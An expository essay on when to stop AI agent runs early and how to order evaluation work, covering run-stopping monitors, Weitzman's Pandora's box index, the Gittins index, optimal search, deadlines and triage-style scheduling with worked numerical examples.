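Time spent is a weaker guide. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed coding runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. But in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found the reverse when they held the task fixed, which suggests that long runs are partly a sign of hard tasks. However, this comparison mixes strong and weak agents, so it does not isolate the relationship between run length and failure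 for one agent on one task, which is the case a team faces.

An error is not a good reason to stop a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful coding runs hit at least one error. Of the successful runs, 92% reacted to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs that did so before recovery became impossible. Most failed runs continued long after they could no longer succeed.

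### What early stopping saves and loses

Agents are slow to recognise their own failures. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models at each turn whether they could still finish the task. On runs that later failed, the models' predictions of success stayed above 70% even after they had used 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model declared the task impossible still saved 28–64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

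A separate monitor can do the watching, but it costs money and sometimes stops a run that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when this pays. Let *g* be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and *r* the share of would-be successes that the monitor stops. The cost per success is multiplied by

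(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

so it falls only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*.

A large model can fail this test on monitoring costs alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol monitored a set of coding runs that cost $28.44, its checks cost $33.20. StopLoss, a set of small models trained on finished runs, cost $0.44 on the same set. It reduced the cost per success by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes. On a harder benchmark, it reduced the cost per success by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

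Total spending fell by about 45% in that second result, but whether this is an improvement depends on how the team can use the savings. A team with plenty of similar tasks could spend the savings on more of them and get more successes for the same total budget. With a fixed list of tasks, the team loses overall if a success is worth more than about 1.6 times its original average cost. In a safety evaluation, the stopped run might have been the one that demonstrated a dangerous capability, and that finding could easily be worth thousands of times the cost of a run.

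Each additional check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that two checks that each keep 98% of successful runs may together keep only 96%. Their monitor reads a model's internal activity and sets the limits for all the checks together. With small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop, it saved up to 60% of tokens while aiming to keep 90% of successes.

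Stricter targets need a lot of data. To certify with 95% confidence that a stopping rule keeps 99% of successes, a team needs about 299 successful runs, even if the rule stops none of them. Evaluators looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour will seldom have that many examples.

### Predicting what more reasoning will bring

*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimates the gain from continuing, rather than the chance of failure. It adds a small trained module to an otherwise unchanged reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). At any point in the working, the module predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly after 512 more tokens, 1,024 more, and so on up to 8,192. The team trained the module by cutting finished reasoning short at regular intervals, making the model answer from each point, and recording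 how often it was right.

Write *ψ*(*t*) for the predicted chance of a correct answer after *t* more tokens, *λ* for the price of a token and *R* for the quality of the best answer so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model continues if, for at least one *t*,

*ψ*(*t*)(1 − *R*) − *λt* > 0.

Because the rule checks every horizon, reasoning continues past a poor next step if a longer stretch looks worthwhile. In the earlier example with chances of 0.05 and 0.40, the rule gives the two attempts a value of 0.43 × 20 − 4 = 4.6. This is below the correct value of 4.7 because the rule subtracts 2 for each attempt, even when the first succeeds and the second is not needed. The formula also assumes that the model can discard a later answer if it is worse, which requires a way to tell.

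The team tested Re-FORC on four sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Re-FORC used 26% less compute on average than fixed token limits and 21% less than a method based on the model's confidence, without losing accuracy. At equal compute, its largest accuracy gain over fixed limits was about four percentage points for each model.

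These savings come from small models and problems with checkable answers, and 8,192 tokens is far fewer than the millions an agent may use. The module is also sometimes overconfident, and then it keeps the model working when it should stop. When *λ* was high, Re-FORC gave a smaller share of its tokens to the hardest problems. This suits a user who wants as many correct answers as possible for the money, but an evaluator trying to find the limit of a model's abilities needs to use tokens on those problems.

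## Ranking items that change only when worked on

A team with one item only has to choose between another attempt and stopping, but a team with several must also compare the items without knowing what any of them will deliver. The economist Martin Weitzman solved one version of this problem, known as Pandora's box, in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes and knows how likely each one is to hold each possible prize. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals its prize. The searcher can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize found.

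A developer choosing a monitor for its AI agents is in much the same position. It will deploy only one design, and testing each design takes evaluator time but shows how good that design is. A design that nobody tests this week will be just as promising next week.

### Weitzman's index

Weitzman gave each closed box an index *G*, the solution of

E[max(value − *G*, 0)] = *c*.

The left-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for someone who already holds a prize worth *G* and will swap it only for a better one. When *G* equals the index, that gain equals the cost *c*, so opening the box and keeping the current prize are equally good. Weitzman's rule is to keep opening the unopened box with the highest index until the best prize in hand is worth at least as much as every remaining index.

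For an item that either passes or fails, the index has a simple formula. Suppose the item is worth *v* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Someone holding *G* gains *v* − *G* if the item passes, so *p*(*v* − *G*) = *c*, which gives

*G* = *v* − *c*/*p*.

The fraction *c*/*p* would be the average cost of one success if the team could keep opening new boxes of the same kind. The formula applies when *pv* is at least *c*. Otherwise, the index is *pv* − *c*, which is negative, and a team with nothing in hand should leave the box closed.

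### When the long shot should go first

Scully and Terenin give an example with two untested options, A and B. Here they are as monitor designs, for a developer that already has a working monitor worth 10:

| Design | Value if it passes | Chance of passing | Cost of test | Expected gain over 10 from this test alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| B | 18 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.6 | 13 |

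One-step look-ahead, which picks the test with the largest immediate gain, starts with A. If A passes, the developer stops, because B's index of 13 is below the 14 in hand. If A fails, the developer tests B. The expected value is

0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10 − 1) − 1 = 11.3.

The index rule starts with B and tests A only if B fails:

0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1) − 1 = 11.4.

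When both designs are good, which happens 10% of the time, a developer that starts with A settles for 14 and never discovers the 18. This lowers its average payoff by 0.4. Starting with B requires a second test more often, 80% of the time instead of 50%, but that lowers the average payoff by only 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that in other examples one-step look-ahead can fall short by an arbitrarily large factor.

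The fallback affects neither index. If the existing monitor were worth 12.5, the developer would still test B, but would not test A if B failed.

### Why the rule is optimal

Robert Kleinberg, Bo Waggoner and Glen Weyl published a short proof in 2016, and *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) extends it to searches with constraints. The idea is easiest to follow with an imaginary investor who pays for every test and, in return, takes any value above a design's index if the developer keeps that design.

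The index is defined so that the expected excess equals the cost of the test. The investor therefore breaks even if the developer keeps every design that turns out to be worth more than its index, and loses money otherwise. So the developer never does worse with the investor than without. With the investor, tests are free and each design is worth its value capped at its index, so no policy can earn more than the expected maximum of the capped values.

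The index rule reaches that limit. If a design turns out to be worth more than its index, it is also worth more than every remaining index, so the developer stops and keeps it. The developer therefore always ends up with the highest capped prize. In the example, the capped prizes are 13 for B if it is good, 12 for A if it is good and 10 for the existing monitor, so the best possible expected value is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.4. Starting with A gives an expected value 0.1 lower because, in the 10% of cases where both designs are good, the developer ends up with a capped prize of 12 instead of 13.

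### Items that take several steps

Gittins's theorem, from the 1970s, generalises Weitzman's rule to items that can pass through many states, changing at random each time the team works on them. An item's Gittins index is the value of a guaranteed alternative that would make the team indifferent between taking that alternative now and working on the item at least once more, with the alternative still available later. For a closed box, this is Weitzman's index.

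Suppose a design is worth 20 with probability 0.3 and a full test costs 2, so its index is 20 − 2/0.3 = 13.3. Now suppose every design must first go through a review that costs 0.5. Half the designs come out as promising, with a 0.5 chance of passing the full test, and half as weak, with a 0.1 chance. The index after the review is 16 for a promising design and 0 for a weak one. Before the review, it solves

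0.5 × [0.5 × (20 − *G*) − 2] = 0.5,

which gives *G* = 14. The review raises the index, even though it adds a cost, because it saves the developer from running full tests on weak designs when it has something better.

Scully and Terenin prove a version of the theorem in which each step brings a reward or a cost and the work ends when one item is finished. In this version, a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an item with the highest index. The same policy is optimal if the work ends only when *k* items are finished, for example when a developer needs two working monitors.

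The rule also minimises the average time at which jobs finish, so it can show when to set a job aside. For a job of unknown length, the team finds the trial period with the lowest ratio of expected time spent to chance of finishing, then works on the job whose ratio is lowest. Suppose one analysis takes either one week or ten, with equal probability, and another takes exactly three. The uncertain analysis has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 for a one-week trial, against 3 for the other, so it goes first. If it isn't finished after a week, it needs nine more, and the team should switch. The two analyses then finish after 5.5 weeks on average, compared with 5.75 if the team starts with the three-week analysis and 7 if it starts with the uncertain one and works on it until it finishes.

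### The discounted version

Gittins originally studied work that goes on indefinitely. Every reward counts, but a reward that arrives *t* slots from now is worth only *β*ᵗ as much as one today, where *β* is between 0 and 1. The index becomes a rate:

*G* = the highest achievable value of (expected discounted reward up to time *τ*) / (expected discounted time up to time *τ*),

where *τ* is any rule for stopping work on the item that uses only what the team has seen so far. The theorem has the same form, and the team always serves the item with the highest rate.

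For a job that takes *t* weeks and then yields a reward of *r*, the index is *rβ*ᵗ(1 − *β*)/(1 − *β*ᵗ). With *β* = 0.9, a one-week job with a reward of 10 has an index of 9.0, and a three-week job with a reward of 25 has an index of 6.7. Doing the short job first gives a total discounted reward of 25.4, compared with 24.8 for the reverse order.

The two versions are closely related. Discounting by 10% a week has the same effect as a 10% chance each week that all work ends, and Scully and Terenin use this equivalence to derive the discounted theorem from the undiscounted one. But the choice of *β* can change the ranking. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, works out the index for Pandora's box when each opening takes one period. Measured as a prize in hand, it solves

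*G* = −*c* + *β* E[max(value, *G*)].

With *β* = 0.95, design A's index falls to 10.8 and design B's to 10.1, so A should now go first. Discounting lowers B's index more because the developer would expect to wait longer for a design like B to pass.

### Weber's proof

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) proves the discounted theorem by imagining a gambler who pays a charge for each slot. An item's fair charge is the most the gambler would pay per slot to work on it now, while free to quit later. It equals the item's Gittins index.

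When an item does so badly that the gambler would quit rather than keep paying its charge, the charge drops just enough to keep the gambler playing. It never rises again, even if the item improves. Under these terms, the expected discounted reward from any policy is at most the expected discounted charges the gambler pays.

Each item has its own falling sequence of charges, which depends only on how that item turns out. Early payments count for more, so the total is largest when the gambler pays the highest charges first. Weber's slides give the sequences 10, 10, 9, 5, … and 20, 15, 7, 4, …, which combine into 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, and so on. The index policy pays the charges in this order. It also breaks even, because it leaves an item only when that item's charge drops, never while the gambler is still recovering earlier payments. The policy therefore earns the largest total that any policy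 could.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof works only if items don't change while they wait. Otherwise an item's charges would depend on when the gambler worked on it, and sorting the charges would no longer determine the order. Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, interpret the index as the price of calendar time at which a task is just worth putting on hold. Their examples are everyday ones, such as a work file that someone puts aside to deal with a family matter and later finds unchanged. A monitor design may also stay the same while it waits, but a test whose questions are leaking online changes even when nobody is working on it.

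The team must also work on one item at a time. With two slots per period, the gambler could not pay charges of 20 and 15 together, since they belong to the same item. In the monitor example, two evaluators testing A and B at the same time would finish in one week, but the expected value would drop from 11.4 to 11.2 because the developer would always pay for both tests.

Independence means that work on one item reveals nothing about the others. Two monitors built on the same language model would violate this, since a weakness in one suggests a weakness in the other. *The Gittins Index Is Optimal for Dynamic Allocation with Conditionally Independent Filtrations* (Wang, 2023) relaxes the assumption by allowing items to depend on a shared history, as long as they are independent once the team knows that history. This relaxation doesn't help if the team discovers the shared weakness only by testing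 one of the monitors.

The team must also know the probabilities, though an item's state can include a belief that changes with evidence. The team then needs a correct starting belief and a correct account of how evidence should change it. In Weber's slides, one drug has worked in two of five trials and another in six of thirteen. With *β* = 0.9, the first drug has the higher index, although its estimated success rate is 0.43 against 0.47, because further trials could show that it is much better. Chen and Urgun show that index rules can still work without a single set of probabilities, for instance when a cautious team judges each item by its worst plausible prospects, provided it judges each item separately.

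There must also be only one way to work on each item. Suppose the developer in the review example can skip the review and go straight to the full test. It should do so if its fallback is worth less than 10, and run the review first if the fallback is worth more. The best way to work on this design therefore depends on what the other designs offer, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a separate score for each design is enough.

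Finally, neither version covers a fixed number of remaining slots. An item that needs two slots may have the highest index and still be worthless when only one slot is left. This seriously limits the indices for evaluators, who often work up to a release date. They can still be a reasonable guide when the date is far away relative to the length of the items.

### Searching for one hidden flaw

A search for a single flaw violates independence but still has a simple optimal rule. Let *p*ᵢ be the current probability that the flaw is in place *i*, *α*ᵢ the chance that one look there finds it if it is there, and *c*ᵢ the cost of a look. The team minimises the expected cost of finding the flaw by always looking where *α*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is highest and updating the probabilities after each look. Ross, in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, credits the result to David Blackwell, while Hall (1976) lists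 Bellman, Blackwell, Black and Kadane as having independently found similar rules.

Suppose the flaw is in place one with probability 0.6 and in place two with probability 0.4, and each look uses the same resources and has a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw if it is in the place searched.

| Look | Probability for place one | Probability for place two | Chance of finding it in place one | Chance of finding it in place two | Where to look |
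|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | One |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.29 | Two |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | One |

After one failure in each place, the probabilities return to their starting values, so the team keeps alternating. It needs 3.4 looks on average. If a look in place one took twice the resources of a look in place two, the team would start with place two, because 0.30/2 is less than 0.20.

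The rule works despite the dependence because a failed look in one place raises the probabilities of all the other places by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Before the search starts, the first, second and third looks in place one have probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075 of finding the flaw, and those in place two have 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These figures don't depend on which looks elsewhere come in between, so the team only has to put the looks in order. Swapping two neighbouring looks shows that the one with the higher probability per unit of effort should come first, because it is more likely, for the same effort, to make the other unnecessary. Black (1965) drew the looks as triangles and arranged them from steepest to shallowest. Because the probabilities at each place fall with every look, this order never puts a place's second look before its first. Weber's proof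 uses the same kind of sorting.

Deciding when to abandon the search is harder. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* covers the case where finding the object earns a reward. If the reward is the same wherever the object is, the best policy is either to search a place with the highest ratio or to stop. But one-step look-ahead can lead a team to stop too early. Suppose the three parts of a system have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of containing the flaw, a thorough search of one part costs 5.5, and finding the flaw is worth 10. The first search has an expected gain of 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so a team using one-step look-ahead would not start. But the chance of success rises to 0.6 on the second search and 1 on the third if the earlier ones fail. A team that continues until it finds the flaw needs 1.7 searches on average and has an expected gain of 10 − 1.7 × 5.5 = 0.65.

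The flaw may also be somewhere that no available test can reach. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* studies this case, with a penalty for stopping without success. The best search order was already known, but the best time to stop was not. The paper shows that a team with *m* places to search can find that time by looking *m* steps ahead, if the penalty meets a certain condition.

All of these results take the starting probabilities as given. If someone planted the flaw and could predict the search order, they would put it where the team looks last. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) covers the theory of such contests, in which the hider tries to make the search as long as possible, so the searcher generally has to randomise the order.

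### When boxes expire

Now suppose the developer has no working monitor and can test one design a week. Designs A and B are as before, with indices 12 and 13. Design C is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and also costs 1 to test, so its index is 8.75. The engineers who built A and C leave after week 1, so the developer must test and adopt either of those designs by then or lose it.

Weitzman's rule starts with B. The other designs are gone by week 2, so the expected value is only 2.6. The best plan is to test C first, adopt it if it passes and otherwise test B, for an expected value of 7.52. The index doesn't account for deadlines, so the rule tests B in week 1 even though B would still be available in week 2.

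Weitzman's rule can lose almost all of the achievable value when boxes expire. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes whose indices are nearly equal. In one version, the box that expires first costs 0.99 to open and holds 100 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. The other costs 0.9899 and holds 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. Their indices are 1 and 1.01, so Weitzman's rule opens the second box, lets the first expire, and earns about 0.01 on average. Starting with the box that expires first earns at least 1 on average.

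No policy can earn more than the expected value of the best capped prize, as before. The earlier proof fails because a policy may no longer be able to reach that limit, since opening the boxes in the order of their indices can put some of them out of reach. Researchers have therefore looked for approximation factors, which guarantee a minimum share of what the best possible policy would earn.

Amanatidis and colleagues study several ways in which time can matter. In one, the costs and chances of unopened boxes stay fixed, but each prize loses value, in its own way, from when the searcher finds it until they take it. This would describe a developer whose test results go out of date while it tests other designs. Their algorithm for this case is a 1.37-approximation, so it earns at least about 73% of what the best policy would.

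The algorithm relies on a prophet inequality, a result about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must accept or reject each immediately. The "prophet" knows all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. If the gambler can choose the order, some order and threshold always give an average of at least 72.58% of the prophet's. Amanatidis and colleagues apply this to the capped prizes. Their algorithm skips boxes whose index is below the threshold, opens the rest in the chosen order, and takes the first prize that reaches the threshold. Since it takes that prize as soon as it finds it, it loses nothing to decay. Decay can only reduce what the best policy gets, so the guarantee holds however fast the prizes lose value.

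This version of the problem was new, so it had no earlier bound. In the general problem, costs and prizes also depend on the date, and the same paper's algorithm is a 21.3-approximation, which guarantees just under 5% of the best value. When no box takes extra time to process, the guarantee rises to about 12%. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even in the easier cases, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

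For deadlines, the first guarantee was about 15.8% of the best value, from Ben Berger and colleagues in 2024. A 2025 paper raised it to just under 25%. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues proved a guarantee of 50%. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Cap each prize at its box's index, as in the proof of Weitzman's rule.
2. For a threshold *t*, calculate how far each capped prize exceeds *t* on average, counting prizes below *t* as zero. Find the set of boxes with the largest total excess, *W*(*t*), among the sets that the searcher can open before their deadlines.
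3. Adjust *t* until *W*(*t*) = *t*.
4. Open the chosen boxes in order of deadline, skipping any with no expected excess. Take the first prize above *t*, or the last prize if none is.

No policy can earn more than *t* + *W*(*t*) on average. It keeps at most *t* plus the amount by which its capped prize exceeds *t*, and the total excess of the boxes it opens averages at most *W*(*t*). When *W*(*t*) = *t*, this limit is 2*t*.

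Let *P* be the chance that at least one of the algorithm's boxes has a prize above *t*. The algorithm collects at least *t* with probability *P*. It also reaches every box with probability at least 1 − *P*, so it collects at least that share of the total excess, *W*(*t*). Its expected value is therefore at least *tP* + (1 − *P*)*W*(*t*) = *t*, which is half the limit. The earlier algorithms lost a factor of two when they chose a good set of boxes and another when they applied the prophet inequality. Qin and colleagues combine the two steps, so they lose only one factor of two.

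In the example with three designs, the threshold is about 5.06 and the algorithm chooses A and B. It tests A in week 1, adopts A if it passes and otherwise tests B, for an expected value of 7.3. This is 97% of the best possible 7.52, while Weitzman's rule gives 2.6. The 50% guarantee is for the worst case. A team with only a few items can calculate the best plan directly.

Both algorithms accept or reject each prize as soon as they see it. This suits a developer that must decide on the spot, but one with time before its deadline could do better by keeping designs in reserve. Qin and colleagues show that no policy that decides immediately can guarantee more than half of what a searcher could earn by keeping opened prizes until the end. For example, one free box might hold 1 for certain and another might hold 100 with probability 0.01. A searcher who can open both and then choose earns 1.99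 on average, while one who must accept or reject the first immediately earns 1.

Fixing the order in advance can also lower the expected result, even if all the boxes have the same deadline. Suppose a team has two free slots and will keep only its best result. It has several modest items, each worth 1 with probability 0.5, and several long shots, each worth 10 with probability 0.04. The team should try a modest item first. If that succeeds, it should try a long shot, because another 1 would add nothing. If it fails, the team should try another modest item. This yields 0.93 on average, while the best fixed order yields 0.88. In the worst example that Qin and colleagues construct, a fixed order yields less than 77.8% of what a flexible one does. Weitzman's original problem has no such gap, because the order of the indices never changes and the results only affect when to stop.

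The developer in these examples keeps only one design, so it loses nothing when a design it would not have chosen expires. If it benefited from every success, each item that expired or lost value while waiting would add to the loss.

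## Items that decline while they wait

Suppose a team benefits from every success and its items get worse while they wait. It has two items, A and B. Each needs one slot and is worth 10 if it succeeds. A's chance of success falls from 0.9 now to 0.8 in the next slot, and B's falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

With one slot, the team should serve A, because 9 is more than 6. With two slots, it should serve B first, because that gives 6 + 8 = 14, while starting with A gives 9 + 2 = 11. A is more likely to succeed in either slot, but waiting only lowers it from 9 to 8, while B drops from 6 to 2.

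If the list gains item C, also worth 10, whose chance stays at 0.8, a team with two slots should serve A and then C, and drop B. That plan gives 17, while any plan that starts with B gives at most 14. The best first choice is therefore A with one slot, B with two slots, and A with two slots once C is on the list. No index policy can choose correctly in both two-slot cases, because adding C can't change whether it ranks A above B.

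### The exchange rule

Write *w*ᵢ(*t*) = *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*) for the expected value of serving item *i* in slot *t*. Suppose a team plans to serve items *i* and *j* in slots *t* and *t* + 1. Swapping them affects nothing else in the plan. Serving *i* first gives *w*ᵢ(*t*) + *w*ⱼ(*t* + 1), and serving *j* first gives *w*ⱼ(*t*) + *w*ᵢ(*t* + 1). So *i* should go first if

*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(*t* + 1) > *w*ⱼ(*t*) − *w*ⱼ(*t* + 1).

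The item that loses more value by waiting one slot goes first. B loses 4 and A loses 1, so B goes first even though A is worth more in both slots.

Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, call this kind of loss the expected cost of delayed action, which is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action after a delay. They used it to help decide which injured patients to transport first, and it had earlier helped NASA's mission controllers decide which possible faults to display.

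The rule also applies to items several slots apart, as long as one of them loses more in every slot between. That item should go first, because its total loss over those slots would be larger. If one item loses more at first and the other loses more later, the order can depend on how far apart they are.

When all chances shrink by the same fraction, the exchange rule is the same as the greedy rule. If every item keeps a share *β* of its expected value from one slot to the next, item *i* loses (1 − *β*)*w*ᵢ(*t*) by waiting, so the item worth most now also loses most. If A and B both halved in each slot, starting with A would give 9 + 3 = 12, and starting with B 6 + 4.5 = 10.5. The ranking never changes, so the greedy rule also chooses the right items when there are too few slots for all of them.

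*Efficiency-Loss of Greedy Schedules in Non-Preemptive Processing of Jobs with Decaying Value* (Chan and Bambos, 2009) cites Dalal and Jordan's 2005 result that a greedy policy is optimal for a queue of impatient users whose rewards all decay exponentially at the same rate. A common rate of decline has the same effect as discounting, so Gittins's theorem applies when there is one slot per period, even if the items differ in length.

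The greedy rule is also optimal in a case that resembles decline by failure. Chan and Bambos describe repeatable jobs whose reward falls each time someone completes them but not while they wait. Choosing the job with the highest reward now doesn't reduce what the others will be worth later.

### An exact solution for items of equal length

The exchange rule orders items once the team knows which ones it will serve, so the team can't use it to work out that B should be dropped when C is available. If every item takes one slot and the team knows how each will decline, the team can choose and order the items in a single calculation.

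The team draws up a table with a row for each item and a column for each slot, and enters in each cell the expected value of running that item in that slot. It then picks cells, at most one in each row and one in each column, to maximise the total. This is the assignment problem. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the table's size, so a list of a hundred evaluations is easy to solve. If *m* evaluators work in parallel, each period gets *m* columns.

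The team loses nothing here by fixing the plan in advance, because each item gets one attempt and its result gives no information about the others. If the team could retry failed items, the best plan would depend on the results, so one table would not be enough.

Improving a plan by swapping neighbours is not a safe substitute for the full calculation. Suppose three items have these expected values:

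| Item | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The order Y, Z, X gives 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. Swapping Y and Z lowers the total to 15, as does swapping Z and X, so a team that tries only swaps of adjacent items would keep this order. It would miss the order X, Z, Y, which gives 21. X is worth more than 4 only in slot 1, so moving it up one place from slot 3 doesn't raise its value.

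*Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value* (Master, Chan and Bambos, 2016) describes a method from emergency medicine for scheduling patients whose condition worsens while they wait. William Sacco and his colleagues asked a group of physicians how patients' health scores would fall over successive half-hours. A linear program then calculates how many patients with each score to assign to each time slot to maximise the expected number of survivors.

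### Items of different lengths

When two items have different durations, whichever goes first delays the other by its own full duration. Suppose both will be served, and item *i* takes *d*ᵢ weeks and loses expected value at a constant rate of ℓᵢ per week while it waits. Then *j* loses ℓⱼ*d*ᵢ if *i* goes first, and *i* loses ℓᵢ*d*ⱼ if *j* goes first. So *i* should go first if ℓᵢ/*d*ᵢ is larger than ℓⱼ/*d*ⱼ.

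For example, one evaluation might take four weeks and lose 2 units of value for each week it waits, while another takes one week and loses 1. The short one should go first, because the long one then loses 2 units while waiting, whereas the short one would lose 4 in the opposite order. This follows the *cμ* rule from operations research, which ranks items by the product of *c*, the value lost per period of delay, and *μ*, the rate at which work on the item finishes. Chan and Bambos note that the rule is not guaranteed to be optimal with several servers.

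The problem gets much harder when there isn't time for every item. Suppose ten working days remain before a release, and one evaluator has three evaluations to choose from. One takes six days and is worth 7, and the other two take five days each and are worth 5 each. The six-day evaluation has both the highest value and the highest value per day, but choosing it leaves four days, too few for either of the others. The two shorter evaluations fit in the ten days and are worth 10 together.

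This is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits in a limited space. Master and colleagues use it to prove that their scheduling problem is NP-hard. In their model, all jobs are present at the start, several identical servers work in parallel, and a server that starts a job must finish it. Durations may be random, with known distributions. Each job's value can fall in any pattern, gradually or all at once at a deadline, as long as it never rises.

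### Three rules that don't plan ahead

Since the best schedule is out of reach for large problems, Master and colleagues study three simpler rules. Each applies whenever a server becomes free:

- The greedy rule starts the job with the highest expected value, allowing for how far it will have declined by the time it finishes.
- The greedy-per-hour rule divides that value by the job's expected duration and starts the job with the highest result.
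- The earliest-deadline-first rule starts the job whose value will reach zero soonest, leaving until last any whose deadline has already passed.

If all durations come from the same probability distribution, the first two rules are identical and earn at least half of what the best possible policy would. The reason is fairly simple when each job takes exactly one slot on a single server. When the best policy serves a job in slot *t*, the greedy rule has either served that job already or still has it available. In the first case, the greedy rule earned at least as much from the job, because values never rise. In the second, it serves a job worth at least as much in slot *t*. Each greedy choice is counted at most twice, once for its job and once for its slot, so the best policy earns at most twice the greedy total.

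The greedy rule cannot guarantee more than half of the best possible total. Suppose one job is worth 0.99 if it goes first and nothing afterwards, while another is worth 1 at any time. The greedy rule starts with the second job and earns 1, whereas the opposite order earns 1.99.

The guarantees are weaker when job durations vary. The greedy rule's approximation factor becomes 1 + 2E[*σ*max/*σ*min], where *σ*max and *σ*min are the longest and shortest durations. For greedy-per-hour, the factor is 2 + Δ, where Δ is the expected longest duration divided by the smallest expected duration. If some jobs always take one week and others always take four, these factors are 9 and 6, so the rules guarantee only 11% and 17% of the best value. Master and colleagues don't know whether either general bound is tight.

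Greedy-per-hour has the better guarantee, but either rule can beat the other. Suppose one job takes one slot and is worth 0.9 if it finishes in the first slot, and another takes two slots and is worth 1 if it finishes by the third. The greedy rule starts with the longer job, for a total value of 1, while greedy-per-hour starts with the shorter one and completes both on time, for a total of 1.9.

Suppose two jobs are both due at the end of the first slot. One is worth 0.9 and always takes one slot. The other is worth 1 and takes one slot with probability 0.99, but 100 slots otherwise. The small risk of a long run nearly doubles its expected duration, so greedy-per-hour picks the first job and earns 0.9, while the greedy rule picks the second and earns 0.99 on average. An agent run that occasionally gets stuck for days could mislead an evaluator in the same way, although a time limit would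 remove most of the problem.

Working to the nearest deadline can fail much more badly. Suppose two jobs are worth 1 each, one due after one slot and the other after two. Each takes one slot with probability *ε* and two slots otherwise. Earliest-deadline-first starts the more urgent job and earns *ε* + *ε*² on average. The greedy rule starts the other job, which is certain to finish on time, and earns 1. When *ε* is 0.9, earliest-deadline-first does better, earning 1.71. When *ε* is 0.1, it earns only 0.11, and as *ε* approaches zero it earns almost nothing, because it spends all the available time on a job that will probably be late.

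*Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines* (Raviv and Leshem, 2018) reviews cases where earliest-deadline-first is optimal, such as when some order would meet every deadline. But the result depends on whether the team sorts by latest starting time or latest finishing time. In the paper's example, one job takes 30 seconds and must start within 10, while another takes 5 seconds and must start within 20. Sorting by latest starting time puts the 30-second job first, so the 5-second job misses its deadline. Sorting by latest finishing time, which is 40 seconds for the long job and 25 for the short one, puts the short job first, and both meet their deadlines.

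### How the rules perform in simulations

The worst cases behind these guarantees seem to be rare. Master and colleagues first simulated problems small enough to solve exactly, with five jobs, two servers and five time slots. They drew 1,000 random cases for each combination of several decline patterns and several duration distributions. On average, the best policy earned at most 10% more than either greedy rule in any combination, and usually less than 3% more. For earliest-deadline-first, the average ratio of the best policy's earnings to the rule's ranged from 1.15 to more than 300,000. Runs in which the rule earned almost nothing can dominate this average, but even the lowest ratio is a 15% gap, larger than any for the greedy rules.

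In larger simulations, with five servers and up to 60 jobs, greedy-per-hour slightly outperformed the greedy rule as the system became more crowded and the jobs more varied. Earliest-deadline-first did best when every job was likely to finish within one slot.

A third set of simulations modelled six operating rooms in the 24 hours after a disaster, with 50 to 200 patients and operations that took two to three hours on average. With up to 75 patients, earliest-deadline-first served more than 95% of them before their final deadline. This was a higher share than the greedy rules achieved, although the total value was a little lower. From about 100 patients, its results collapsed because patients who were close to death and needed long operations filled the rooms while others deteriorated. The greedy rules' results worsened only gradually. Master and colleagues recommend greedy-per-hour in general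 and advise against earliest-deadline-first for patients because nobody can know in advance how many patients will cause its results to collapse.

### Triage after a disaster

Much of this theory comes from research on triage, the sorting of casualties when there are too many to treat at once. *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage* (Argon, Ziya and Righter, 2007) examines when the patients closest to death should go first. In its model, one medical team treats one patient at a time, and a patient who waits too long dies. The team aims to treat as many patients as possible. It knows how quickly each type of patient is likely to die and how long treatment is likely to take.

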